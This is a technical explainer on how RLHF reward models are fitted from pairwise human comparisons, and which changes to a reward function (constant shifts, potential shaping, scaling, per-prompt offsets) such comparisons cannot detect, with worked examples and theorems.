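# Whether reward models inherit the invariances of the preference comparisons they are trained on

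## From human comparisons to a reward model and a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system using people's choices between examples of behaviour, instead of a score that a programmer wrote by hand. It suits tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but would struggle to write a rule for it. In the standard form of the method, developers first use the choices to fit a reward model, a learned function that gives a numerical score to a behaviour. They then train the system to score well on that model.

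A comparison shows which of two answers a person prefers but not how good either one is, so many different reward functions can fit the same set of comparisons. Whether this does any harm depends on which differences between those functions the comparisons leave unsettled, and on how developers later use the scores.

### Comparing, fitting, optimising

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the method to modern neural networks and tested it on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and marked which was better, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. Each answer typically took three to five seconds, and a task needed several hundred to several thousand answers. A neural network fitted to the answers predicted a reward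 for each moment of play, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent to maximise the predicted reward. Contractors kept comparing clips of the agent's newest behaviour while both the reward network and the agent were being trained. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback.

The best-known version for language models is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the method. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that people had written. For about 33,000 prompts, labellers then ranked four to nine of the model's responses to the same prompt, and each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. OpenAI trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters to predict the rankings, then used a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO to tune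 the language model to score well on the reward model.

That recipe is now four years old and makes up a smaller share of the work than it once did. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes RLHF as one part of a longer process that also includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Some developers also skip the separate reward model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons. Despite these changes, developers still use pairwise comparisons and the statistical model that turns them into scores.

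### Trajectories and returns

Reinforcement learning describes behaviour as a sequence of steps. At each step the system is in some state and takes an action, which leads to a new state and earns a reward. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions, usually at random with certain probabilities. A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions from a starting state, and a fragment is a finite piece of a trajectory that may start anywhere in it. The clips in the 2017 experiments were fragments, and the two clips in a pair generally began from different states.

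The return of a trajectory or fragment is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor gamma:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With gamma at 0.9, a reward three steps away counts for 0.9³, or about 73%, of its undiscounted value. If gamma is 1, a reward counts the same no matter when it arrives.

Text generation fits this scheme in two ways. The first treats the whole response as a single action. The prompt is the state, and the episode ends once the reward model scores the response. This is called a bandit problem, and Ouyang and colleagues describe their training environment in these terms. The second treats each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) set out this version in *From r to Q*. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, each action adds one token to the end, and the trajectory stops at a special end-of-text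 token. The transitions are deterministic, since adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls the two views trajectory-wise and token-wise.

In practice, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, developers learn the score as though the whole response were one action, then use a reinforcement learning algorithm that works token by token, assigning the whole score to the last token. If a four-token response scores 2, its rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 2, and its return is 2 when gamma is 1. With gamma at 0.9, the return would be 1.46, and the same score would add less to the return of a longer response. Lambert notes that implementations usually set gamma to 1, so that all the tokens count as parts of the same action.

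Assigning a reward to each token also creates an ambiguity that assigning one reward to the whole response does not. Token rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 add up to 2 as well, and comparisons of finished responses give no evidence about which division of that total is right.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

People disagree with each other, and with themselves on another day. Ouyang and colleagues found that their trained labellers agreed on about 73% of comparisons. A reward model therefore has to predict the probability of a choice, and nearly all of them do so with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. Give each item i a positive strength pᵢ and suppose that

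P(i preferred to j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, pᵢ = exp(rᵢ), turns this into

P(i preferred to j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings estimates how likely one is to beat the other. The score of a clip or token sequence is the sum of the rewards at each step.

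Training then looks for the reward model under which the recorded choices are most probable. For a prompt x with preferred response y₁ and rejected response y₂, the loss is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ),

and training minimises its average over all the comparisons.

Suppose the reward model gives the preferred response a score of 2 and the rejected one a score of 1. The difference is 1, the predicted probability is 0.731, and the loss is 0.313. Adding 100 to both scores leaves all three unchanged. The gradient is also the same. It pushes the preferred score up and the rejected score down with equal force (0.27 each), so it puts no pressure on any offset they share. More comparisons would not determine that offset, because the loss for each one depends only on the difference between its two scores.

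Ouyang and colleagues note that the loss is "invariant to shifts in reward", and before the reinforcement learning stage they add a constant to the reward model so that the human-written demonstrations score zero on average. Christiano and colleagues likewise rescaled their predicted rewards to have zero mean and a constant spread. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that pairwise data identify only differences in reward, so one must either normalise the scores or read them purely as comparisons. The invariance does not require the exact logistic curve. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however large the gap in reward, but the prediction still depends only on that gap.

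### What the policy maximises

The last stage trains a policy π, for a language model a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Simply maximising the expected score tends to go wrong, because the reward model is imperfect and a policy that strays far from ordinary text can find responses that score well for bad reasons. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the fine-tuned model from before the reinforcement learning began. The result is the KL-regularised objective:

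maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · E[ KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ) ].

Here x is a prompt from the training set and y is a response that the policy produces. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to its starting point, even where moving away would increase reward. InstructGPT's training applied the penalty at every token, which gives the same total because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the log-ratios of the tokens sum to the log-ratio of the response.

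Adding 100 to every score raises the first term by 100 for every policy and does not change the penalty, so the policies keep their order. Comparisons also do not rule out more complex changes than adding a constant, and these need the same check.

### Ambiguity in the data and tolerance in the use

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, supply a general way of making it. Let R* be the true reward function, the one that supposedly lies behind people's choices. A data source is a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data it would produce. For comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, f(R) is the complete list of choice probabilities, one for every pair that people might compare. A learner with unlimited data gets to know f(R*), and a sensible one settles on some reward function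 R' that fits, meaning that

f(R') = f(R*).

Nothing in the data favours R* over any other R' that passes this test.

An invariance of f is a change to the reward function that leaves the output of f unchanged. For example, adding 100 to the reward of every whole response is an invariance of the choice probabilities between them. If f has any invariances, the reward function is only partially identifiable from it, meaning that even unlimited data of that kind fit more than one reward function. Skalse and colleagues group all reward functions by the output of f they give, and a learner can end up with any member of the group that contains R*.

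This is an idealisation in two respects, both of which they acknowledge. Real datasets are finite, which leaves more reward functions standing than the theory does. The framework also takes for granted that people really do choose in the way f describes, and a learner with the wrong f may settle outside the right group altogether. (Their theorems concern endless trajectories with gamma below 1, but the definitions here do not depend on that.)

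A use of the reward function is another function, g. It might return the best policy, or a ranking of responses, or a yes-or-no verdict on a single response. The use is safe with data from f when, for every R' and R*,

f(R') = f(R*) implies g(R') = g(R*).

The ambiguity tolerance of g is the set of changes to the reward that don't affect g's output, so the condition means that any change that doesn't affect f's output doesn't affect g's output either.

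Suppose a prompt has two responses, A and B, with true scores of 2 and 1. The comparison data reveal only the probability that people choose A, which is 0.73, so the learner may settle on any scores that put A 1 point above B, such as 102 and 101, or 0.5 and −0.5. If the scores are used to pick the better response, the ambiguity is harmless because A always scores higher. If they are used to accept B only when its score is above zero, B is accepted under its true score of 1 but rejected under a learned score of −0.5. Whether the ambiguity matters therefore depends on how the scores are used.

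### What it means to inherit an invariance

Skalse and colleagues also prove that g has all the invariances of f whenever f(R) alone determines g(R), meaning that there is a function h such that g(R) = h(f(R)) for every reward function R. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then applying h to both sides gives g(R₁) = g(R₂). They describe this as g inheriting the invariances of f.

We can compute the ranking of A and B from their choice probability by checking whether it is above one half. Adding 100 to both scores does not change the probability, so it cannot change the ranking either. The ranking also stays the same under some changes that do alter the probability. For example, raising A's score from 2 to 5 moves the probability from 0.73 to 0.98 but leaves A ranked first. Each step of computation away from the reward function can add invariances but never remove them. So if an intermediate object is too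 ambiguous for a given purpose, further processing cannot fix this, although information from a different source might.

Training a reward model takes the comparisons, a random seed and the developers' settings, and produces a network. If the true reward were 100 higher for every response, people would make the same choices with the same probabilities, and training would produce the same network. In this sense, a reward model inherits the invariances of its comparisons. The network still outputs definite numbers, such as 2.3 rather than 102.3 for a given response, but that level comes from the initial weights, regularisation or a normalising step like the one in InstructGPT, not from people's choices. A policy trained on the network inherits the same invariances, provided that nothing else in its training carries information about the true reward. This is a problem if two true rewards produce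 identical comparisons but require different policies, because the pipeline will return the same policy for both.

Researchers also call a reward model "invariant" if paraphrasing its input doesn't change its scores. In that sense the reward model stays fixed and the wording of its input changes, whereas the invariances above are changes to the reward function with the inputs fixed. Current reward models do poorly on paraphrase. *reWordBench* (2025) alters inputs in ways that preserve their meaning or their ranking, and found that strong models lost a good deal of accuracy, sometimes falling well below random guessing. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that judge robots from video. It rewords the goal and counts the trajectories that a model marks as a failure under one wording and a success under another. Better training can reduce such errors. When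 *reWordBench* trained a model to give paraphrases similar scores, the drop in accuracy on one hard set of chat questions shrank by roughly half. Comparisons can also help, at least with reworded responses. If people choose a response and its paraphrase equally often when comparing the two, the Bradley–Terry model fits only when their scores are equal, though the comparison doesn't determine whether both scores are, say, 1 or 101.

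## What comparisons of trajectories leave undetermined

Adding 100 to every score is the simplest change that leaves every comparison the same. When the reward arrives step by step, many more changes do this, because very different step rewards can produce the same return. The most important are known as potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. Researchers first valued it because it never changes which policy is best.

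### Potential shaping

Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with the one restriction that terminal states, where the episode is over, get zero. The shaped reward for going from state s to state s′ by action a is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Each step adds to the reward the discounted potential of the state it reaches and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. With gamma at 0.9, a step into a state with potential 4 adds 3.6. The next step subtracts 4, which is discounted to 3.6 because it comes one step later, so the two terms cancel.

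The same cancellation runs along the whole trajectory. Over n steps from s₀ to sₙ, the discounted extras add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂), and so on up to the last step. Mathematicians say that such a sum telescopes. Only the two ends survive:

G′ = G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

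This is the formula for a fragment. For a whole trajectory the term with sₙ goes as well. If the trajectory stops in a terminal state, Φ(sₙ) is zero by definition, even when gamma is 1. If it runs forever, gamma is below 1 and Φ is bounded, then γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to nothing, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains. Either way

G′ = G − Φ(s₀).

Potential shaping with Φ subtracts the potential of the starting state from the return of a whole trajectory, whatever values Φ takes at later states. The amount subtracted is therefore the same for any two trajectories that start in the same state. It is also the same for trajectories with different starting states if Φ has the same value k at every starting state, in which case the potential is called k-initial. If k is zero, no return changes.

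If episodes never end, adding a constant c to the reward at every step is a special case of potential shaping. Setting Φ to −c/(1 − γ) in every state makes γΦ − Φ equal to c. With γ = 0.9 and c = 1, Φ is −10 everywhere and the return of every trajectory rises by 10. This fails when episodes end, because Φ must then be zero at the terminal state. Adding 1 per step raises the return of a five-step trajectory by about 4.1 and that of a ten-step trajectory by about 6.5, which shifts choices toward the longer one.

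### Two paths

Suppose an agent can take path A or path B from the same starting state. Each path has two steps and one state in the middle, and then the episode ends. The discount factor is 0.9. Path A earns 0 and then 10, so its return is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Path B earns 5 and then 3, so its return is 5 + 0.9 × 3 = 7.7. The difference is 1.3, and under the Bradley–Terry model people choose A with probability 0.786.

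Now set Φ to 2 at the start, 4 at A's middle state, −3 at B's middle state and 0 at the end.

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Path A, first step | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6 |
| Path A, second step | 10 | 10 + 0 − 4 = 6 |
| **Path A, return** | **9** | **1.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 7.0** |
| Path B, first step | 5 | 5 + 0.9 × (−3) − 2 = 0.3 |
| Path B, second step | 3 | 3 + 0 + 3 = 6 |
| **Path B, return** | **7.7** | **0.3 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.7** |

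Both returns fall by 2, the potential of the starting state. The difference is still 1.3 and the choice probability is still 0.786, so no number of comparisons between the finished paths can separate the two reward functions.

Comparisons of single steps separate them easily. In the original reward the first steps earn 0 on path A and 5 on path B, and people who saw only those steps would choose A's about 0.7% of the time. After shaping the first steps earn 1.6 and 0.3, and people would choose A's 78.6% of the time. The second steps alone give 99.9% before shaping and 50% after. (All this assumes that people judge a fragment by the reward inside it and ignore where it leads, which is doubtful.)

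### If people reported exact returns

Potential shaping is one change to the reward that comparisons of whole trajectories do not detect. To find out whether there are others, Skalse and colleagues examined each possible kind of data and proved, for most kinds, exactly which changes remain undetected.

Skalse and colleagues consider environments with finitely many states and actions, where transitions may be random. The reward for a transition may depend on the state the agent leaves, the action it takes and the state it reaches. Trajectories are infinite, but the setting also covers episodes that end, since a terminal state can loop back to itself forever with zero reward. A transition is possible if the environment can produce it, and reachable if it also lies on some possible trajectory from a starting state. Trajectories from starting states never contain unreachable transitions, so data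 about these trajectories cannot constrain the rewards for unreachable transitions. They call this freedom in the rewards a mask of the unreachable transitions.

The most informative data would be the exact return of every possible trajectory from a starting state, as if people graded path A at 9 and path B at 7.7 instead of choosing between them. Theorem 3.7 of the paper shows that even these returns determine the reward only up to zero-initial potential shaping and a mask of unreachable transitions.

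The telescoping sum already shows that zero-initial shaping preserves every return. It is harder to show that nothing else does, apart from the mask. Suppose R and R′ give the same return to every possible trajectory from a starting state. Let s be a reachable state, and fix a fragment of n steps that leads from a starting state to s. For any continuation from s, the return of the whole trajectory is the fragment's return plus γⁿ times the continuation's return. The whole trajectory has the same return under R and R′, and the fragment's return under each reward doesn't depend on the continuation. So the continuation's return under R minus its return under R′ must be the same for every continuation from s. Call this difference Φ(s).

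The reward of a step from s to s′ equals the return from s onwards minus gamma times the return from s′ onwards. Therefore

R′(s, a, s′) = [G(from s) − Φ(s)] − γ[G(from s′) − Φ(s′)] = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

which is potential shaping. At a starting state the opening fragment is empty, so Φ is zero there.

If we lower the start's potential from 2 to 0 in the two-path example and keep the other values, path A earns 3.6 on its first step and 6 on its second, and path B earns 2.3 and 6. The returns are 9 and 7.7, as before. So knowing each path's exact return is not enough to determine how much of it each step earned.

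How much freedom this gives depends on the reward function's inputs. Many researchers use only the state and the action. A shaping term also contains Φ(s′), the potential of the next state, which the state and action may not determine if transitions are random. Fewer potentials are then allowed. If transitions are deterministic, as in token-by-token text generation, the state and action determine s′, so every potential is allowed.

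### Noisy choices between whole trajectories

People in RLHF choose instead of grading. Skalse and colleagues model their choices with a slightly more general version of the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(first preferred to second) = σ( λ(G₁ − G₂) ).

The positive number λ measures how reliably people pick the trajectory with the higher return. When it is near zero, they choose almost at random, and when it is very large, they almost never make mistakes. The usual formula sets it to 1.

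Because the logistic function always rises, it has an inverse:

G₁ − G₂ = (1/λ) · log( P / (1 − P) ).

For the two paths, P is 0.786 and log(0.786/0.214) is 1.3, which is the true gap between their returns. Comparing every other trajectory with a single reference trajectory therefore gives every return relative to the reference's return. Since the reference's return is unknown, the choice probabilities determine the return function only up to an added constant. Repeating the argument from the exact grades with a constant k in place of zero gives Theorem 3.9, which states that noisy comparisons of whole trajectories determine the reward up to k-initial potential shaping and a mask of unreachable transitions.

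Ideal choices therefore determine everything that exact grades do except a single number, which one exact grade for one trajectory would supply. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if each of two data sources rules out some reward functions that the other does not, the two together leave less ambiguity than either alone.

The potential must have the same value at every starting state because the data include pairs of trajectories that start in different states. If Φ were 2 at one starting state and 0 at another, trajectories from the first would lose 2 points relative to trajectories from the second, which would shift choices between them. Such a difference in potential has no effect on comparisons between trajectories that share a starting state, such as responses to the same prompt, so those comparisons cannot be used to detect it.

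Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, describe translation of the reward as the only source of invariance in ordinary learning from preferences. This is correct if the reward is one number per trajectory, because adding the same constant to all of those numbers is the only change that preserves every choice probability. If a reward model assigns numbers to individual steps, that constant becomes a potential that developers may choose freely at every state except the starting and terminal ones. Drago and colleagues mainly study people who weigh several objectives and may answer that two trajectories are incomparable, and they find that translation is no longer the only invariance in that setting.

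### Noisy choices between fragments

The two-path example suggested that comparing fragments reveals more about the reward. In theory, noisy comparisons of all possible fragments determine the reward of every transition except impossible ones (Theorem 3.8), so no ambiguity from shaping or an added constant remains.

The proof takes one line. A fragment of length zero, a single state in which nothing has happened yet, has a return of exactly zero. A fragment of length one has a return equal to the reward of its one transition. The probability that people prefer the second to the first is therefore σ(λR), and

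R(s, a, s′) = (1/λ) · log( P / (1 − P) ).

The first step of path A earns 0 under the original reward, so people would prefer it to nothing half of the time. Under the shaped reward it earns 1.6, so they would prefer it 83% of the time. The mask is also smaller than before, because fragments may start anywhere, including in states that no trajectory visits. Only the rewards of transitions that cannot happen remain undetermined.

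Skalse and colleagues attribute this strong result to the very flexible comparisons they permit, including those between a single transition and an empty fragment. It is hard to imagine asking a contractor whether one second of a video game is better than no game, and the answer would be useful only if the contractor valued no game at exactly zero. The empty fragment is not strictly necessary, since comparing fragments of different lengths can also reveal a constant added to every step's reward. If the constant is 1 and gamma is 0.9, a one-step fragment gains 1 and a two-step fragment gains 1.9, so choices between the two would expose the change. Comparisons between fragments of equal length, the usual kind, leave the constant undetermined. Skalse and colleagues do not work out what happens in general when fragments have a minimum or maximum length, and they list this as a problem for later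 work.

### Choices without noise

In this theory, people who never make mistakes provide worse data than people who sometimes do. Suppose that people always choose the fragment with the higher return, and that the second reward of path A rises from 10 to 20. The returns of path A's possible fragments change from 0, 10 and 9 to 0, 20 and 18, while those of path B's remain 5, 3 and 7.7. The order of the returns across both paths is unchanged, so these people would make the same choice in every comparison. If people instead chose according to the Bradley–Terry model, their probability of preferring path A to path B would rise from 78.6% to more than 99.99%.

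How often people pick the worse path indicates the size of the reward gap. Under the original reward, they pick it 21.4% of the time because the gap is only 1.3. If they never made mistakes, their choices would show only which path has the higher reward. Noiseless choices between definite outcomes are therefore what economists call ordinal data, in which only the order of the values is meaningful. Noisy choices of the Bradley–Terry kind are cardinal data, because the relative sizes of the gaps are meaningful too.

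Noiseless comparisons of trajectory fragments show which fragment has the higher return, but not by how much. How much this loss matters depends on the environment, so Theorem 3.10 gives two bounds rather than an exact answer. In every environment, these comparisons cannot detect positive scaling, which multiplies all rewards by the same positive number, or changes to the rewards of impossible transitions. On possible transitions, any change they cannot detect is what Skalse and colleagues call a zero-preserving monotonic transformation, which keeps all the step rewards in the same order and every zero at zero. This is because comparing two single steps shows which has the higher reward, and comparing a step with an empty fragment shows whether its reward is positive, negative or zero, so a change to any of these facts would change the result of some comparison.

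Comparisons can be strict enough to leave only the overall scale of the reward function undetermined. For example, an environment might have one state and two actions, where the first action earns 1 and the second earns 1 + γ, with γ the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, taking the second action once earns 1.9, the same as taking the first action twice (1 + 0.9), so people would be indifferent between the two. Any other reward function that fits the comparisons must preserve this tie, so its reward for the second action must be 1.9 times its reward for the first.

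At the loose end, let an agent choose once among three actions that earn 1, 2 and 3, after which the episode ends. Rewards of 1, 2 and 100 produce the same order, and so does any increasing set of positive numbers. (The example in the paper for this end has a single non-zero reward, and with only one such reward every permitted change is also a rescaling. It takes at least two to show the difference.)

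The invariances of noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories are harder to characterize. The noiseless order follows from the noisy choice probabilities, so it inherits their invariances. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change the order either. Theorem 3.11 accordingly lists k-initial potential shaping, positive scaling and a mask of unreachable transitions, but the list is incomplete. For the agent with one choice, shaping lowers all three returns by the same amount, and scaling multiplies them all by the same factor. Neither can turn returns of 1, 2 and 3 into 1, 2 and 100, though that change also preserves the order of the three trajectories. The paper does not determine the full list.

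Noiseless comparisons do not show how much better one outcome is than another, which matters when outcomes are uncertain. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives the example of a safe action that always earns 0 and a risky one that may end in a win or a loss. Comparing the outcomes ranks the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss, but does not reveal whether the win is large enough to justify the risk. Such comparisons therefore cannot always identify the best policy.

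### What it takes for noise to be informative

Noisy choices reveal more than noiseless ones only if the learner knows how the probability of a mistake varies with the gap, and Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise lack the property they rely on. Suppose that people pick the better item 80% of the time whatever the gap. A gap of 0.1 and a gap of 50 then produce the same data, so the noise adds no information to what noiseless choices would give. The learner will also misjudge the gaps if it assumes a logistic curve when people's errors follow another one. On the cumulative normal curve, a probability of 0.786 corresponds to a gap of 0.79, and a probability of 0.95 to a gap of 1.64. The logistic curve gives 1.30 and 2.94. The larger gap is 2.1 times the smaller on the normal curve and 2.3 times on the logistic curve, so using the wrong curve distorts the relative sizes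 of gaps as well as their units.

The learner also has to know λ to recover the scale of the reward, because the choice probability depends only on the product λ(G₁ − G₂). A probability of 0.786 means a gap of 1.3 if λ is 1, but a gap of 0.65 if λ is 2. When λ is unknown, Theorem 3.9 still holds with positive scaling added to its list. In practice developers set λ to 1, so the scale of the resulting scores reflects how consistent the labellers were as well as how strong their preferences were.

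Finally, the theorems assume that people compare every pair many times, because a single choice does not reveal a probability. With 100 answers about paths A and B, the estimate of their gap would be 1.3 with a standard error of about 0.24, which is usable. For two items with a gap of 5, people choose the better one 99.3% of the time. All 100 answers would agree in about half of such experiments, and the gap that best fits unanimous answers is infinite. An overall agreement rate, such as the 73% that OpenAI found among the labellers for InstructGPT, cannot replace repeated comparisons of each pair, because it averages over pairs with small and large gaps. A reward model can combine answers about different pairs, but its estimate of any one gap then depends on how well the network generalises from the others.

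### Choices between lotteries

People can also provide cardinal information without making mistakes if they choose between lotteries. A lottery is a probability distribution over trajectories, such as a coin flip between trajectories A and B. Suppose people always choose the lottery with the higher expected return.

In the earlier example, an agent chooses once among rewards of 1, 2 and 3. A coin flip between 1 and 3 has an expected return of 2, so people would be indifferent between the flip and a certain 2. If the rewards were 1, 2 and 100, the flip's expected return would be 50.5 and people would always choose it. Comparing a lottery with a certain outcome can therefore distinguish these two reward functions, which noiseless choices between definite outcomes cannot do.

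The same trick measures any trajectory. Fix a best and a worst trajectory, and look for the probability p at which people are indifferent between a third trajectory and a lottery that yields the best with probability p and the worst otherwise. The return of the third is then

G = p · G(best) + (1 − p) · G(worst).

Doing this for every trajectory determines the whole return function once the returns of the best and worst trajectories are given. Those two returns can be any numbers, as long as the best is higher than the worst, so the zero point and unit are arbitrary. The return function is therefore determined up to a positive affine transformation, which multiplies every return by the same positive number and then adds the same constant. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern established this for choices in general in the 1940s.

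Skalse and colleagues translate this back into step rewards. Multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies every return by it, and adding a constant to every return corresponds to k-initial shaping. Preferences over lotteries therefore determine the reward up to k-initial potential shaping, positive scaling and a mask of unreachable transitions (Theorem 3.12). Noisy choices with an unknown λ determine it up to exactly the same changes. Lotteries need no particular error curve, but they do require people to maximise expected return and to judge gambles between whole trajectories, which is much harder than judging the trajectories themselves.

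### Comparing every conceivable trajectory

A later theorem appears to contradict the conclusion about noiseless choices. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that if gamma is at least 0.5 and two reward functions put all conceivable trajectories in the same order, then their return functions are positive affine transformations of each other. The conceivable trajectories are all infinite sequences of states and actions, including those that the environment could never produce.

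*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, over all conceivable trajectories, affine changes to the return correspond exactly to potential shaping and positive scaling of the reward. Noiseless comparisons of all conceivable trajectories therefore fix the reward up to k-initial shaping and scale, as comparisons of lotteries do, with no mask because no transition is left out. Conceivable trajectories may begin in any state, so Φ must equal k everywhere, and the shaping only adds the same constant to the reward of every step.

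The theorem works because a long trajectory can substitute for a lottery. Let gamma be 0.5 and let three actions earn 1, 2 and 3, this time in an episode that never ends. Choosing the middle action forever returns 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4. Choosing the best action once and the worst action ever after returns 3 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4. The two trajectories tie, just as a guaranteed 2 ties with a fair coin flip between 1 and 3. If the best action earned 100, the second trajectory would return 101 and they would no longer tie.

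The proof generalises this. A trajectory's return is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the pair's reward times the discounted number of times it occurs. These discounted counts always add up to 1/(1 − γ). A trajectory that uses only two pairs splits this total between them, and when γ is at least 0.5 some sequence achieves any given split, for much the same reason that any number can be written in binary. So for every pair with a reward between the best and worst, some sequence of the best and worst pairs ties with it exactly, and the tie determines its reward relative to theirs.

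When gamma is below 0.5, some splits are impossible. With gamma at 0.4, a sequence that uses the best pair on the first step gives it a weight of at least 1, and any other sequence gives it at most 0.67, so no sequence can give it a weight between the two. Skalse and Abate do not know whether the theorem needs the condition, but they point out that researchers nearly always set gamma higher, typically to 0.9 or more.

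Some lower limit on gamma is necessary. With gamma at 0.1 and rewards of 1, 2 and 3, each return is a decimal number whose digits are the rewards, so the first step at which two trajectories' rewards differ decides which is better. If the rewards are 1, 2 and 3.5 instead, the first difference still decides, because it is worth at least 1 at that step and all later steps together can offset at most 0.28. The two reward functions rank all trajectories in the same order, yet neither is a shaped or rescaled version of the other.

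Skalse and Abate were asking a different question, whether a reward function can express risk aversion. Economists often model a cautious person as maximising the expected value of a concave function of money, such as its logarithm. Taking the logarithm of every return preserves the order of the trajectories, so if the logarithms were themselves the returns of some reward function, by the theorem they would have to be an affine transformation of the original returns. Except in trivial cases they are not, so no reward function has them as its returns. Many functions on trajectories share a given order, but few of them are sums of discounted step rewards, which is why the order alone determines so much.

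None of this conflicts with Theorem 3.10, which covers only the trajectories possible in one particular environment. If the agent chooses once among three actions and the episode then ends, it cannot take the best action once and the worst forever after. Nobody compares that trajectory with another, so the tie never comes up, and rewards of 1, 2 and 100 fit the comparisons as well as 1, 2 and 3. Skalse and Abate mention a similar case, a tree-shaped environment where paths only branch and then stop in states with zero reward. Their theorem fails there if one counts only the possible trajectories. They still consider the full set more relevant, arguing that a reward function built around the limits of one environment would produce different behaviour in another.

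That is a sensible position for someone who designs a reward function by hand. It is less useful to someone who learns one from comparisons, because people normally judge behaviour that a system has produced. Text generation is a tree, since no earlier state ever returns. Even a noiseless ranking of every response to a prompt would be consistent with any scores that put the responses in the same order. Any information in ordinary comparisons about how much better one response is than another comes from how often people contradict each other and themselves.

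## What the comparisons used in practice leave undetermined

The theorems about trajectories assume that people compare every possible pair, including long fragments with short ones and trajectories that begin in different states. In practice, people usually compare clips of one fixed length in work on games and robots, and responses to the same prompt in work on language models. Both restrictions leave the reward function some freedom that the theorems rule out.

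### Clips of equal length

Christiano and colleagues always paired clips with the same number of steps. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), a follow-up, used clips of 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds of play. In both, a clip's score is the undiscounted sum of its step rewards. Christiano and colleagues note that leaving out the discount assumes people don't care when in the clip something happens. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still starts from the same formula.

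Suppose that one 25-step clip scores 5 and another scores 4, so that people prefer the first with probability 0.731. Adding 3 to the reward of every step raises the scores to 80 and 79, and the probability stays at 0.731. In general, a constant c adds kc to every clip of k steps, and

(G₁ + kc) − (G₂ + kc) = G₁ − G₂.

Theorem 3.8 rules out such a constant only because it allows comparisons between fragments of different lengths.

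The last layer of a reward network typically has a bias that adds such a constant to every output, and the gradient of the loss with respect to this bias is zero. Christiano and colleagues trained several networks on different samples of the comparisons and normalised each one separately before averaging them. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) lists four earlier works that acknowledge the free constant, which can do harm when episodes vary in length.

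Skalse and colleagues left open what happens in general when fragments have a minimum or maximum length, but a short argument covers fragments of exactly k steps without discounting. If a change to the step rewards raises the score of every k-step fragment by the same amount C, that change must repeat every k steps along any trajectory. Moving a fragment forward one step drops its first step and adds a new one at the end. The scores before and after the move must both rise by C, so the reward change must be the same at the dropped step and the added step.

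In most games this leaves only a constant undetermined. Suppose the agent can stand still. The total reward of a clip of k identical standing steps rises by C, so the reward for each standing step rises by C/k. If the agent stands still for k steps and then does anything at all, the reward for each later step also rises by C/k, because the change repeats every k steps.

Comparisons can leave more undetermined when the environment follows a fixed cycle. If day and night alternate at every step whatever the agent does, adding 1 to the reward at each day step and subtracting 1 at each night step leaves the score of every 24-step clip unchanged. Clips of 25 steps would reveal this change, because a clip that starts by day has 13 day steps and 12 night steps, while one that starts at night has the reverse.

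### A free offset for every prompt

With language models, labellers usually see two responses to one prompt x, and the probability of their choice depends only on the gap between the two scores. Choose any function c that gives each prompt a number, and let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). Then

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂),

so every choice probability stays the same. The number c(x) is the prompt offset. Its value at one prompt places no constraint on its value at another, so a dataset with a million prompts leaves a million offsets free.

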